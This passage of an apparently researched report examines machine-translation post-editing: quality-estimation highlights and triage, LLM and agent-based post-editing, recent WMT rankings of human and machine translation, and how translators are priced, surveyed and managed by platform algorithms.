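- The last group saw words that at least two out of three other professionals had changed when they post-edited the same text. This was meant to show how much near-ideal highlights could help.

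None of the highlights made post-editors consistently faster. Differences between individuals mattered more, and those who were fast in a preliminary test generally stayed fast. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on medical texts, in some cases taking twice as long, but the same proportion were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlight in a medical abstract may prompt a long terminology check, whereas an awkward phrase in a social media post is quick to fix.

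Highlights also changed how much people edited. Translators into Italian edited more with them, changing 12 to 16 percent of the text instead of about 5 percent. Translators into Dutch edited less, changing 9 to 11 percent instead of 14 percent. With only three people in each group, individual habits could explain some of these differences. Still, the Italian figures suggest that highlights can lead people to change passages they would otherwise have accepted.

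The highlights most clearly helped translators catch serious mistakes. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as a reversed negation or a wrong number, and translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of them. Yet most translators did not think the highlights helped them find errors they would have missed. Several found the highlights distracting, and some decided to ignore them and check every sentence.

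This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the Taylorist argument, in which software directs and the worker follows. These translators resisted the directions, even though following them would sometimes have helped. But they were in an experiment and could remove the highlights with a button. If an agency paid only for work on highlighted words, translators who ignored the highlights would lose pay.

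In *QE4PE*, human judges found that post-editing greatly improved the drafts in both kinds of text. A widely used automatic metric underestimated these improvements and registered none for the medical texts. The study cannot show whether post-editing is faster than translating, because nobody translated from scratch.

### Sending only the doubtful segments to people

A translator working with highlights still sees the whole text. Agencies and other translation buyers can also use quality estimation to decide which segments a person sees at all. Sarti and colleagues describe this sorting, or triage, as widespread in the industry.

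The MT system translates everything, and quality estimation software gives each segment a score. The project manager sets a threshold. Segments above it go straight to the customer, or into the finished file as locked text, and segments below it go to a post-editor. Segments in a middle band may get a quick check.

Suppose a document has 1,000 segments and the software passes 700 of them. If 2 percent of those contain a serious error, 14 bad segments reach the customer without anyone having read them. The other 300 go to a post-editor, who may find that 200 were fine. Raising the threshold for passing a segment would let fewer errors through, but the agency would have to pay someone to read more good segments. The best threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, which is greater in a safety warning than in a product review.

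Working on only the 300 doubtful segments is a different job from working on the whole 1,000-segment manual. The post-editor no longer gets the easy sentences that allowed a faster pace, and loses much of the context unless the software displays the segments it approved. The post-editor also has no control over errors in those segments. If one of them uses *Deckel*, the manual will be inconsistent even if the post-editor uses *Abdeckung* everywhere else.

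Quality estimation has also become less dependable as translations have improved. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested whether software would rank eight machine translations of a text in the same order as human experts' scores did, using nearly 400 texts. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and zero is chance agreement, the best of the usual quality estimation tools scored 5 for translation into Chinese and 9 for Russian. Language models that compared the translations in pairs did better, scoring up to 23 and 31.

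These figures suggest that scores are a poor guide to which of two fluent drafts is better. Even the language models picked the best of the eight translations for at most 37 percent of the Russian texts and 22 percent of the Chinese ones, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Scores may still be useful for triage, because spotting a badly broken translation is easier than ranking eight mostly decent ones. But an agency that relies on them to bypass the translator is taking a risk that it may not be able to measure.

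### Language models that post-edit

Language models can also correct the draft themselves. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) describes a system in which one model looks for errors and supports its findings with reference material, and another then corrects the draft under an "edit contract" that limits what it may change. In tests on specialist texts in two language directions, further rounds of correction after the first added little. The system separates planning from execution more strictly than is possible between a manager and a human post-editor, who can always disagree with an instruction.

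Models are still weak at specialist terminology. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, from the German university FAU, reports on a competition to post-edit English-to-Turkish scientific translations using a glossary. A small model trained for the task beat GPT-5.2, but the models were still well behind human experts at following the terminology that experts had chosen.

Other developers divide the whole job among AI agents, language models that carry out a task in several steps and can check each other's work. In *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)*, Briva-Iglesias and Dogru (2025) built one system in which agents acting as translator, reviewer and editor, all running on the same model, worked in sequence. A second system allowed the three agents up to three rounds of revision. They compared both systems with Google Translate and two single models on a legal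 contract and a news text, translating from English into Spanish, Catalan and Turkish.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a single model designed to reason before answering, got the best human ratings in five of six comparisons, and the system with repeated revision won the other. The sequential system used about five times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) as a single translation, and the one with repeated revision used about fifteen times as many. The rankings have little value today because the two texts totalled only 653 words and the models are now old. The cost may also matter less than the title suggests, since fifteen times the price of one machine translation is still far less than a translator would charge.

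Systems from 2026 take the idea further. In Wu and colleagues' entry for that year's Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition, two models each translated a text and then revised their translation seven times. The instruction for each revision was essentially to translate the text again and make it better. One of the two models then compared versions 142 times to choose among the 16. Several more entries in the conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, have "agent" or "agentic" in their titles, including one that combines several translations and then checks the result.

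These systems draft, revise and choose between alternatives, much as a careful translator does. If an agency uses one, the post-editor receives a draft that has already been revised. The remaining errors are likely to be ones that several rounds of checking missed, and the post-editor can expect to read many good segments before finding one.

### Where the best systems stand in late 2026

WMT has human judges mark errors in machine translations and, for some language pairs, in the human reference translations too. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed these results. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it ranked first in none of the three. It was second from Japanese into Chinese and eighth from English into Spanish, while two human translations from English into German ranked sixth and ninth out of 19. Over the three years,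 between 19 and 87 percent of human segments had at least one error, depending on the language pair.

The human translations in these tests vary in quality depending on who supplied them, as they do on the commercial market, and they are not the best that people can do. They are still a reasonable comparison for the pump manual, because an agency's customer also gets an ordinary translation by an available translator.

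The number of errors found also depends on how the judges work. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues had 13 professional translators re-examine English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 competition without time pressure, comparing one human translation with the seven best systems. The original judges had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and found an average of 0.65 errors, while the professionals spent more than six minutes and found 4.66.

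In this closer reading, the human translation and the best system, Dubformer, were almost level on overall quality, both scoring 83.9 out of 100. When errors were weighted by seriousness, Dubformer had a lower error score than the human translation (8.2 compared with 9.4), and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also scored slightly lower than the human. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may already have overtaken human translators in accuracy but are still behind in fluency. This is nearly the reverse of what post-editors have learned to expect, since the usual worry about neural MT is that it reads well but gets the meaning wrong.

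Those systems were from 2024, and the models have improved since. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes an extended version of the 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the top systems, and the 2026 test as significantly harder.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* offers a direct comparison between post-editing and translating from scratch. In the 2026 competition, its error-finding software ranked post-edited human translations first or second in every language pair where they appeared, with an average rank of 1.3. Human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table. The ranking comes from a language model, which might prefer text drafted by another model, and FACET's developers say they need human judgments to interpret the ranking. But if that preference fully explained the ranking, the unedited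 machine translations should have done as well as the post-edited ones.

In widely used language pairs, the best machine translation is now at least as accurate as an ordinary human translation, so translators can no longer assume that starting from scratch will give a better result. A good post-editor can still improve the machine's output, though probably more by refining style and terminology and catching the occasional serious error than by correcting the meaning of many sentences.

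### Deskilled correction, or translation with a new resource?

Critics see post-editing as repetitive correction of a machine's work, but Moorkens, Way and Lankford point out that translators who dislike it seem to object less to MT itself than to how companies build MT into the job.

Olohan sees post-editing as one activity within translation, alongside others such as editing fuzzy matches. Translators had been correcting stored sentences for years before neural MT arrived, and few people considered this a separate occupation. Many translators also choose to use MT. Olohan cites a survey of 7,363 translators and interpreters from the end of 2019, in which 55 percent used it, sometimes on jobs where the client had not asked for it. Of those users, 52 percent said it made them faster, but only 23 percent said it improved the quality of their work.

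The creativity experiments are the critics' best evidence, because they show that professionals translate less inventively when they start from a machine draft. Merali's results also support the critics, since better models helped less skilled translators most. Evidence that post-editing still takes a translator's knowledge supports Olohan's view. The professionals in *QE4PE* greatly improved the drafts, and the 2026 rankings suggest that post-editing can produce better translations than either the machine or the translator alone.

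These findings are compatible, because post-editing can demand as much knowledge as translation while giving the translator less to decide. If deskilling means a loss of both skill and judgement, the critics are right about part of the job. Translators spend less of their time composing sentences and may get worse at it, although none of these experiments lasted long enough to show that. The critics are on weaker ground when they treat the remaining checking as easy, because the translator has to notice when a fluent sentence omits words such as "at least".

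Whether translators can reject a machine draft and whether they can see the whole text probably matter more than whether they are given a draft. A freelancer who has the whole manual, and can replace the draft of the pump instruction with the shorter German version, is using MT as a resource. A post-editor who receives only the segments that software has marked as doubtful, with instructions to change as little as possible, can exercise much less of the judgement that Olohan assumes translators have.

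The other is time. Popov and colleagues found seven times as many errors as the original judges, but they changed the reviewers, the method and the time available. A second group of reviewers, who used the original method and did not need a translation degree, spent about two and a half minutes and found 3.34 errors per segment. Careful reading evidently finds mistakes that a half-minute reading does not, so a post-editor whose rate allows only half a minute per segment will miss many of them, however skilled.

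## How the pieces are priced

The pump instruction about dry running has 21 English words, so at 6 cents a word it earns a post-editor €1.26. To make €40 an hour, the post-editor has just under two minutes to read the English, compare the German, notice that "at least" is missing and put it in. If the sentence takes four minutes, the post-editor's pay falls to about €19 an hour, and the agency's costs stay the same. Under other pricing methods, the agency or its client would pay for the extra two minutes.

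### Five ways to price a manual

Most agencies pay by the word. In *Will Pricing Models for Language Services Change?*, Stroman (2025) relays a newsletter from the trade news service Slator reporting that 87 percent of language companies in a 2024 survey still priced this way. The alternatives differ mainly in who loses money when a job is harder than expected.

| Method | What the buyer pays for | If the text is hard or the draft is poor |
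|---|---|---|
| Word rate | Each word, usually of the source text | The translator works longer for the same money |
| Line rate | Each standard line, a fixed number of characters | The translator works longer for the same money |
| Hourly rate | The time the job takes | The buyer pays more, unless it has capped the hours |
| Project fee | The finished job | The translator works longer, but can read the text before naming a fee |
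| Edit distance | The changes the translator makes to the machine draft | The buyer pays more for corrections, but nothing extra for research or thought |

Counting words in the source text lets both sides know the price before work starts. If the words are counted in the translation instead, a wordier version can earn more. The fully post-edited German version of the pump instruction has 22 words and the fresh translation has 16, so at 10 cents per target word, the post-edited version would earn €2.20 and the fresh translation €1.60.

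Hourly pay looks safest for the translator, though much depends on how the agency measures the hours. In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) analysed productivity records from the translation company TranslateMedia, covering 90 million words and 879 linguists. The company's software deleted any pause longer than two minutes, which excluded breaks but also longer spells of research or reading the client's instructions. TranslateMedia used the records to study productivity. If an agency calculated pay in the same way, a translator who spent ten minutes finding the correct name of a valve would not be paid for that time.

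Edit-distance pricing has the opposite weakness, because it ignores time. The fully post-edited pump instruction differs from the draft by one added word and two replaced words, about 14 percent of the sentence. The price would therefore be low, even though the post-editor had to check every word to find the missing "at least". If the draft had been perfect, the post-editor would have done the same checking for even less. Terribile found that edit distance does not correlate strongly with speed, and warns companies not to use it as a substitute for measuring productivity.

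In *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training*, Girletti and Lefer (2024) compared three of these methods on the same machine translation post-editing (MTPE) task. Twenty master's students in Belgium used MateCat, a program that records time and edits, to fully post-edit a 196-word description of an indoor garden kit. The teachers then had them calculate their pay at 8 cents a word, at €30 an hour, and on an edit-based scale that ran from 1 cent a word for an untouched draft to 10 cents for one almost entirely rewritten.

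| Pricing method | Lowest pay | Average pay | Highest pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rate | €15.68 | €15.68 | €15.68 |
| Time, by the minute | €2.00 | €8.63 | €32.50 |
| Edit distance | €7.84 | €8.62 | €15.68 |

The averages reflect the tariffs the teachers chose, so they do not show that word rates pay best. The differences between students are more informative. Time-based pay gave the slowest student sixteen times as much as the fastest. Word pricing gave everyone the same sum, which came to about €64 an hour for a student of median speed but €14 for the slowest. These hourly figures are too high, because MateCat does not count the time someone spends reading a segment and leaving it unchanged.

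Before doing the sums, nine of 20 students thought time-based pricing was the fairest method for everyone involved, and seven chose edit distance. Afterwards, ten of 15 said they would like to use word rates themselves, and none chose edit distance. The shift might reflect self-interest rather than changed views about fairness, since word rates had paid most of them best.

### Match discounts

A word rate rarely applies to every word. Agencies use a grid that sets a percentage of the full rate for each kind of match in the translation memory. Suppose the pump manual has 10,000 words and the full rate is €0.10:

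| Kind of segment | Words | Share of full rate | Words that count | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches and repetitions | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | €20 |
| Fuzzy matches | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 | €150 |
| No useful match | 5,000 | 100% | 5,000 | €500 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 6,700 | €670 |

The job pays €670 instead of €1,000, or 6.7 cents for each word in the manual.

Each percentage in the grid implies a working speed. A translator who translates 500 new words an hour earns €50 an hour on the last 5,000 words. To earn the same on the matches, the translator has to get through 1,000 words an hour for fuzzy matches and 5,000 for exact matches, or 83 a minute. That speed is possible for a safety warning that occurs forty times, but much too fast for checking whether "it" in each stored sentence still refers to the filter.

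There is a strong case for some discount, because a client who has already bought a sentence has good reason not to pay full price for it again, and changing "inlet" to "outlet" takes less work than writing a new sentence. But the scores used to set the discounts measure that work crudely. The valve sentence scores below 90 percent if the software counts words and above 90 percent if it counts characters. If the agency's grid changes the rate at 90 percent, the choice of formula changes the translator's pay for the same correction.

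Software also makes it easy to overlook the original word count. MateCat displays a "payable words" figure, which it calculates from memory matches and previously edited machine output. When Girletti and Lefer's students worked out what they wanted to charge, most multiplied their rate by the number of source words, but some used the payable words and got extremely low prices.

The critics have a good argument here. In 1980, a translator who charged by the word applied one rate to the whole manual. Today's software can sort the same manual into price bands in seconds, and machine translation lets the agency ask for a discount even on the 5,000 words that have no match in the translation memory.

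### How much faster a post-editor has to work

The effect of a lower rate depends on how much faster the work goes:

effective hourly rate = word rate × words per hour

A translator who switches to post-editing earns the same per hour if the increase in speed makes up for the cut in the rate:

break-even speed-up = translation rate ÷ post-editing rate

*Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a survey of freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland, has the best recent figures for individual countries. In Belgium, agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. At those rates, translators have to post-edit about 1.67 times as fast as they translate (0.10 ÷ 0.06) to earn the same hourly income. Someone who translates 500 words an hour has to post-edit 833 to earn the same €50. With the medians, €0.09 and €0.05, the ratio is 1.8. These figures are rough,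 because 90 people reported a translation rate and only 40 a post-editing rate.

Elsewhere the discounts are similar or smaller. *In search of a fair MTPE pricing model* (Sakamoto and Bawa Mason, 2024) puts the typical reduction at 25 to 40 percent, so a translator has to work 1.33 to 1.67 times as fast to earn the same. The French translators' society has given 70 to 80 percent of the translation rate as the usual price for full post-editing, but as little as 30 percent for light post-editing. At 30 percent, a translator has to work more than three times as fast.

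Match discounts can raise the threshold further. If the agency applies the same grid to both kinds of job, the ratio stays at 1.67. If it pays the full rate for translation but applies the grid above to post-editing, the manual yields €402 instead of €1,000, and the post-editor has to work two and a half times as fast.

The formula also leaves out work that machine translation does not speed up, such as reading the instructions, writing to the project manager and sending an invoice. If a 1,000-word job involves half an hour of this work, a translator who does 500 words an hour needs two and a half hours in all and earns €100, or €40 an hour. The same job pays €60 as post-editing. To earn €40 an hour, the post-editor has to finish in an hour and a half, which leaves one hour for the text, so the break-even speed-up rises from 1.67 to 2. A discount therefore hurts post-editors most on small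 jobs, unless the agency pays a minimum charge.

Measured gains in speed have often fallen short of these thresholds. In a 2019 experiment on banking and finance texts, which Terribile cites, translators from German into French went from 585 words an hour to 934 when they post-edited. At the Belgian averages, their pay would have fallen from €58.50 an hour to €56. Translators into Italian went from 453 words an hour to 495, which would have cut their hourly pay from €45 to about €30. Today's drafts are much better, so more translators should now reach the 1.67 threshold, but the average gain for one language pair is a poor basis for setting the discount in another.

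How post-editing is defined also affects its price. In *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, do Carmo and Moorkens argue that agencies justify the lower rate by treating post-editing as a form of revision, in which someone checks a finished translation. In their view, MT output is only a set of suggestions, and the post-editor turns them into a translation and is responsible for it. They cite a 2018 estimate that post-editing paid 60 to 65 percent of the full word rate, close to what Belgian agencies paid six years later.

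They also dispute the time savings on which the discounts are based. In many of the best-known productivity studies, people worked on isolated sentences in a simplified program, without the client's terminology, style guide or translation memory. The participants were students in some studies and professionals working under ideal conditions in others. The gains were smaller when researchers measured productivity in real production settings. The companies nevertheless generalised from the better results to all kinds of work.

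This objection holds against a standard discount but not against discounts in general. If a translator finishes the manual in half the time, a client will reasonably expect to pay less, whether the agency calls the work revision or translation. But agencies usually set the rate without checking their records to find out how long that kind of job takes.

### Rates and satisfaction in Belgium and Switzerland

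Girletti and Lefer received 176 valid answers from Belgium in the summer of 2024 and 194 from Switzerland in the following autumn and winter. They recruited through the national translators' associations and social media, and about two-thirds of respondents in each country belonged to a professional association. The Swiss respondents had an average of 22 years in the profession, compared with 16.5 for the Belgians. Among those who translated, 41 percent of the Swiss worked for agencies, compared with 78 percent of the Belgians.

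The survey asked which pricing method suits freelancers best. For translation, 51 of 104 Belgians chose word rates and 32 chose hourly rates. In Switzerland, where line rates are common, 60 of 149 chose line rates and 36 chose hourly rates. For revision and post-editing, large majorities in both countries wanted to charge by the hour (for post-editing, 59 of 81 Belgians and 76 of 94 Swiss). They explained that the quality of the draft varies too much for a fixed price per word.

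Belgian agencies mostly ignored this preference. Belgians described 79 post-editing arrangements with agencies, of which 63 paid by the source word and only nine by the hour. For revision, the agencies used word rates and hourly rates about equally. They applied match discounts in 72 percent of translation arrangements and 81 percent of post-editing ones. In Switzerland, direct clients were the main buyers of post-editing, and they paid by the hour in 44 of 62 cases.

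Average rates, with the Swiss figures in euros, were as follows:

| Service | Belgium, direct clients | Belgium, agencies | Switzerland, direct clients | Switzerland, Swiss agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, per source word | €0.12 | €0.10 | €0.27 | €0.17 |
| Revision, per hour | €47.99 | €37.94 | €94.17 | €60.27 |
| Post-editing, per hour | One answer | €33.04 | €99.03 | €53.01 |

The hourly figures for post-editing with agencies come from only seven Belgians and six Swiss, but they suggest that hourly pay is not always higher than pay by the word. At €0.06 a word, a Belgian post-editor needs to do only 551 words an hour to match €33.04, and many people can manage that with a decent machine draft. Freelancers seem to prefer hourly pay because it protects their earnings when the draft is bad.

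Direct clients paid more than agencies in both countries, and the gap was widest in Switzerland. Other surveys have found the same pattern. *Freelance Translator Rates* (Walker, Ivins and Lambert, 2024) analysed answers from 692 members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, most of them living in the UK. Direct clients generally paid more at every level of experience. Word and hourly rates both rose during a translator's first ten years and then tended to level off. A translator with 25 years' experience may therefore charge about the same per word as one with 12. If the more experienced translator earns more per hour from word-rate work, it is probably because they translate faster.

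Among Swiss freelancers, 60 percent were satisfied with their income and 27 percent dissatisfied, compared with 38 percent and 49 percent in Belgium. Higher living costs in Switzerland offset some of the extra pay. The Swiss group also had more experience and more direct clients, and Girletti and Lefer suspect that some dissatisfied translators had already left the profession and so did not respond. The difference therefore does not show that hourly pricing made the Swiss more satisfied.

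People in both countries gave similar reasons for being unhappy with what they earned from particular clients and services. They mentioned low rates 104 times, difficulty in raising rates 46 times, agencies' unfair business practices 40 times and irregular demand 27 times. Most were satisfied with their usual pricing method, even when they would have preferred another. Girletti and Lefer conclude that low rates cause much more dissatisfaction than the way buyers calculate them.

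Their separate report on the Belgian answers, *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), makes this conclusion less clear-cut for post-editing. More than 70 percent of Belgians were satisfied with word pricing for translation, but only half of the 47 who commented on word pricing for post-editing were satisfied with it. For revision, fewer than half liked word pricing, while almost 90 percent liked hourly pricing. Of the 52 Belgians who post-edited for agencies, 21 percent were satisfied with their income from it, compared with 33 percent for translation through agencies and 67 percent for translation for direct clients.

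The pricing method is also hard to separate from the rate. Some Belgian translators complained that agencies expected them to post-edit certain segments for nothing. This could be seen as a problem with the method, because the grid values those segments at zero, or simply as low pay. An agency could keep paying by the word and satisfy many of its translators by raising the rate. It could also switch to hourly pay on the same budget, but the translators might then find that it allowed too few hours.

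Overall, 64 percent of respondents in Belgium and 73 percent in Switzerland were satisfied with their careers. They most often mentioned how fulfilling they found the profession, followed by the freedom of freelancing. The most common complaints were low income and anxiety about AI.

### Why agencies stay with word rates

In September 2022, Sakamoto and Bawa Mason held a 90-minute online discussion in which they asked senior managers of eight mostly small and medium-sized agencies to explain their pricing choices. Britain's Association of Translation Companies, where Bawa Mason had a part-time consultancy role, chose the participants. Six of the eight had filled in a questionnaire beforehand. All six used word rates, three also used hourly rates, and three also used edit distance.

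The managers found hourly rates least useful because clients want to know the price before commissioning work. Translation is often a small part of a larger budget, and one manager called hourly pricing "too up-in-the-air" for such clients. This manager's clients would not accept an open-ended bill, so the agency had to get a fixed price from the translator or carry the risk itself. The managers acknowledged that hourly pay was better for translators.

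Word rates gave clients the certainty they wanted, but the managers found it hard to set a fair discount. A good translation memory contains sentences already made consistent, whereas a machine may translate the same term in different ways. One manager said the translator then has to put in "a heck of a lot more effort" to unify the text. An agency with in-house translators can test a sample first, but one that uses only freelancers usually cannot. Two managers said they found it more profitable to combine translation memory and MT than to use translation memory alone.

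The agencies were most critical of edit distance. Four had some experience of it, but three of these used it only with certain clients and paid their translators in another way. Two did so at the risk of losing money. One manager complained that the tools count keystrokes but not the time spent thinking about a sentence, so good translators refuse the work. Another worried that dishonest translators would make unnecessary changes to increase their pay. The final price is also unknown until the job is over, and one agency could not pay its freelancers until its own client had worked out the bill.

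Sakamoto and Bawa Mason note that Félix do Carmo had also objected in 2020 that edit distance is normally out of proportion to the effort of post-editing. Translators, academics and agency managers all seem to agree. Pricing by edit distance probably survives partly because of large clients, since some of these agencies encountered it only when a client insisted.

The managers disagreed about speed. One thought post-editing had become easier to offer to translators, because better drafts let them earn more than they would by translating. Another observed that people who are "being paid for speed" stop doing research. Yet most of the managers' clients expected perfection at the lower price of machine translation. Sakamoto and Bawa Mason compare this to what the management scholar Steven Kerr called "the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B". An agency may advertise careful post-editing,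 but its translators will respond more to a tariff that rewards speed.

Some managers hoped that large technology companies would build software to choose the best pricing method for each job. Sakamoto and Bawa Mason are sceptical, because nobody can reliably predict how much effort a particular translator will need for a particular text. They also worry that such software would suit the large agencies that favour speed and leave smaller ones with fewer options.

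The eight managers' account explains why word rates persist even though many freelancers would rather charge for post-editing by the hour. The client wants a fixed price, the agency wants a margin, and a word rate lets the agency pass the risk of a bad draft to the freelancer. However, eight managers' opinions don't represent the whole trade, and agencies have an interest in blaming their clients.

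### Taylor's bargain and the post-editor's

Taylor's Schmidt earned 60 percent more for loading almost four times as much iron, so his pay per ton fell by more than the 40 percent discount that Belgian post-editors face. But Schmidt knew that he would earn more if he met the target. A Belgian post-editor has to work 1.67 times as fast as when translating to earn the same amount per hour, and about 2.7 times as fast to earn 60 percent more.

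Taylor also studied the job before he set the pay, but agencies often fix the post-editing discount without evaluating the machine output, according to Sakamoto and Bawa Mason. One exception is the agency Acolad, which has two linguists test each MT system, according to Girletti and Lefer's classroom article. One judges the output, and the other post-edits while the agency tracks time and edits. Acolad uses the results to set a discount for every job with that system and language pair. The article also mentions a simpler method from an RWS company blog, in which the translator post-edits for an hour, then divides their usual hourly rate by the number of words completed. A translator who charges €50 an hour and completes 700 words would charge about 7 cents a word for the rest of the job.

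Translated, the agency that develops MateCat, has published a *fair rate policy* under which a translator's hourly pay rises by half the percentage increase in their speed. The company gives the example of Hanna, who translates 600 words an hour and earns €24 an hour. If better machine translation raises her speed by 50 percent, to 900 words, her hourly pay rises by 25 percent, to €30, while her rate per word falls from 4 cents to 3.3.

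In general, if speed rises by a proportion *s*, the rule gives:

new word rate ÷ old word rate = (1 + *s*/2) ÷ (1 + *s*)

This rule is more generous than Taylor was. Under it, Schmidt would have earned about $2.74 a day instead of $1.85. It is also more generous than the usual discount for post-editing. Translated applies the rule to improvements in machine translation over time, but one can also apply it to the switch from translation to post-editing. A 40 percent cut in the word rate would then be fair only if translators became five times as fast, in which case their hourly pay would triple.

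Taylor had seen workers respond to rate cuts by "soldiering", or working slowly on purpose, and all these schemes carry a similar danger. The agency managers and the Belgian students both foresaw that post-editors paid by the edit would make needless changes. The students also thought people might work slowly when they charged by the hour. Word rates remove both temptations, but the buyer can still cut the rate later. Translated announces its cuts in advance and bases them on the average time translators take to edit a word, which MateCat measures. If the average speed rose to 900 words an hour, a colleague of Hanna's who still managed only 600 would earn €20 an hour instead of €24.

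## How platforms allocate, time and monitor the work

Translated can calculate average editing times because translators use MateCat, which runs in a web browser and records their work as they do it. Some companies use records like these to decide who gets the next job. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, time, monitor and rate work. It is easiest to observe on translation platforms, websites where freelancers find jobs and often do them.

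### One job on Gengo

Gengo is a platform for short, quick translations and now belongs to Lionbridge, a large translation company. Gengo explains its rules in detail on its help pages. Suppose the pump manufacturer uses the platform to order a German version of a 400-word product description.

Translators on Gengo have to pass a test before taking any work. Jobs then appear on an online dashboard, which can make a sound when a new one arrives. Gengo also sends email alerts, but the company's *How do I claim jobs* warns that someone else may have taken a job before the translator opens the message. The first person to start a job gets it, and nobody else can open it. Translators can do only one job at a time, and those who use bots to claim jobs risk suspension.

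Gengo's screen shows the deadline above and below the text. If the time runs out, Gengo pays nothing, even for a nearly finished translation, and offers the whole job to others. Its staff may extend a deadline by up to half, with a maximum of 48 hours, but they can refuse anyone who asks more than four times a month. Translators can occasionally give back a job without penalty, but repeated cancellations without good reason are grounds for termination.

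After delivery, the customer has five days to request corrections, and the translator has 24 hours to make them. Gengo also has reviewers check jobs at random and whenever a customer rejects one. The reviewers cannot choose whose work they check. The software calculates a score from 0 to 10, based on the number and seriousness of the errors and the length of the text. According to Gengo's *Your overall Translator Score*, translators should get at least 7 in every review, and the system automatically demotes them if their score falls below 5. Gengo's *What is a re-review request and how do I submit one?* explains that translators can appeal, for example if a reviewer has marked something as an error that the customer had asked for.

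In about 2013, Gengo's *Translator performance scorecards, better job allocation* introduced a measure of words per hour, timed from picking up a job to submitting it. The company suggested a speed of about 250 and planned to base access to jobs on speed and quality instead of on who clicked first. Today, according to Gengo, jobs are again first come, first served, and the scorecard concentrates on quality. A good record still helps, because customers can reserve jobs for the translators they prefer.

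### Software that ranks translators

Translated's *T-Rank* describes a program the company uses to rank translators for each new job on more than 30 factors, including subject knowledge, daily output, and the quality and punctuality of their previous work. An earlier list from MateCat (2017) also includes communication skills. Project managers make the final choice. After delivery, the project manager, reviser and customer rate the translator, and the program uses these scores in later rankings.

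Moorkens reports a test in which Translated compared the T-Rank program with the usual choices of experienced managers. T-Rank agreed with them 54 percent of the time, which was better than the average manager but worse than the best one. This suggests that T-Rank imitates managers fairly well, but it does not show that either chose the best translator.

Other platforms use different information. Smartcat's *Understand AI-powered linguist matching on the Marketplace* lists translators' rates, availability, client reviews and how similar the new text is to texts they have already translated. Moorkens also describes an index from the software company Wordbee that combines job acceptance, punctuality, corrections and user ratings. Clients receive it as a report, which helps them decide whom to use again.

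The wxrks recruitment page *Take your translation income to the next level!* describes the closest monitoring. The company's system reviews every segment, generates "dozens of automated quality data points" and uses translators' performance to decide who is eligible for jobs. The company presents this as a meritocracy, but an advertisement cannot show how well the system works.

| What the software records | Documented use | What remains uncertain |
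|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and cancellation of jobs | Gengo can exclude people who keep cancelling, and Wordbee's index includes acceptance | Whether ignoring offers lowers a translator's rank elsewhere |
| Delivery time | Gengo pays nothing after the deadline, and Translated includes punctuality in its ranking | How much one late job costs a translator |
| Work on each segment | MateCat's average editing times help to set rates, and wxrks uses data on quality to decide who can get jobs | Whether time per segment affects anyone's next offer |
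| Reviewers' and customers' scores | Gengo demotes translators with low scores, and Translated includes scores in its ranking | How much each score counts |

### What managers learn from working online

In *Translating in the Cloud Age*, Garcia (2017) was one of the first to ask what working online means for translators as workers. Garcia compares three ways of working. A translator with only a word processor delivers a translation. A translator who uses a translation memory can also deliver paired source and target segments for later use. Working online adds metadata, such as how long the job took and how much a reviser changed.

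Garcia argues that metadata gives the manager an advantage, because translators can see their own figures but the manager can compare everyone's. A client used to need several projects to find out how good a translator was, and the two could negotiate a price. On the marketplaces Garcia examined, the company usually set the price and the first approved translator to accept got the job. Some conventional agencies had adopted the same system but still let translators enter their own rates.

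In October 2016, the lowest rates for translators were 5.4 US cents a word at One Hour Translation, 3 cents at Gengo and 1.4 cents at TextMaster. At Garcia's assumed speed of 250 words an hour, translators would earn $13.50, $7.50 and $3.50 an hour. The US minimum wage was $7.25. TextMaster's $3.50 was less than half of that but more than five times the Mexican minimum wage, so a rate too low for a translator in the US could still attract one in Mexico.

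Straker, an agency that paid by the hour, selected translators for speed, much as Taylor's team had chosen Schmidt. It said that only two in ten applicants met its benchmarks and that its translators averaged 687 words an hour, against an industry average of 360.

Garcia used company websites and earlier research and did not survey translators. The rates are also ten years old. The argument about metadata is less dated, because the rankings at Translated and wxrks depend on the kind of comparison Garcia described.

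### Working for the score

Translation scholars use "norms" to mean shared expectations about what makes a good translation. Moorkens adds "algorithmic norms", meaning what a translator has to do to meet the criteria of the software that allocates work. A translator who wants another job has to produce the clear, accurate text that readers want and also meet the software's criteria, which may include replying quickly and delivering early.

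A freelancer translating a pump manual may be unsure which of two parts "cover" refers to. Asking the client would help the manual's reader, but the deadline might pass before the client answers. A guess takes no time and may never affect the translator's score. The platform's deadlines therefore encourage guessing, even if the platform never tells translators to guess.

Moorkens acknowledges that human managers also like translators who reply quickly and deliver on time. But a manager may know that a reliable translator has been ill, whereas a program may simply offer that person less work. Translators may also have to guess what the program measures. Gengo publishes its pass mark, but Translated has not revealed how much each factor in T-Rank counts. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive is partly meant to make such systems more transparent.

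Moorkens notes that little research has examined how algorithmic management affects translators. Some of the best illustrations come from anonymous interviews in The Linguist (2019), the magazine of Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists. One Hour Translation gave translators up to ten minutes to accept a job and set the deadline purely by word count. Lara, an interviewee, said that newcomers had to do many tiny jobs to earn a track record. Mina disliked reviewing other people's translations without pay but could not avoid it entirely, because it improved her rating, which brought her more offers. Reviewers also got credit for finding errors, which caused conflict.

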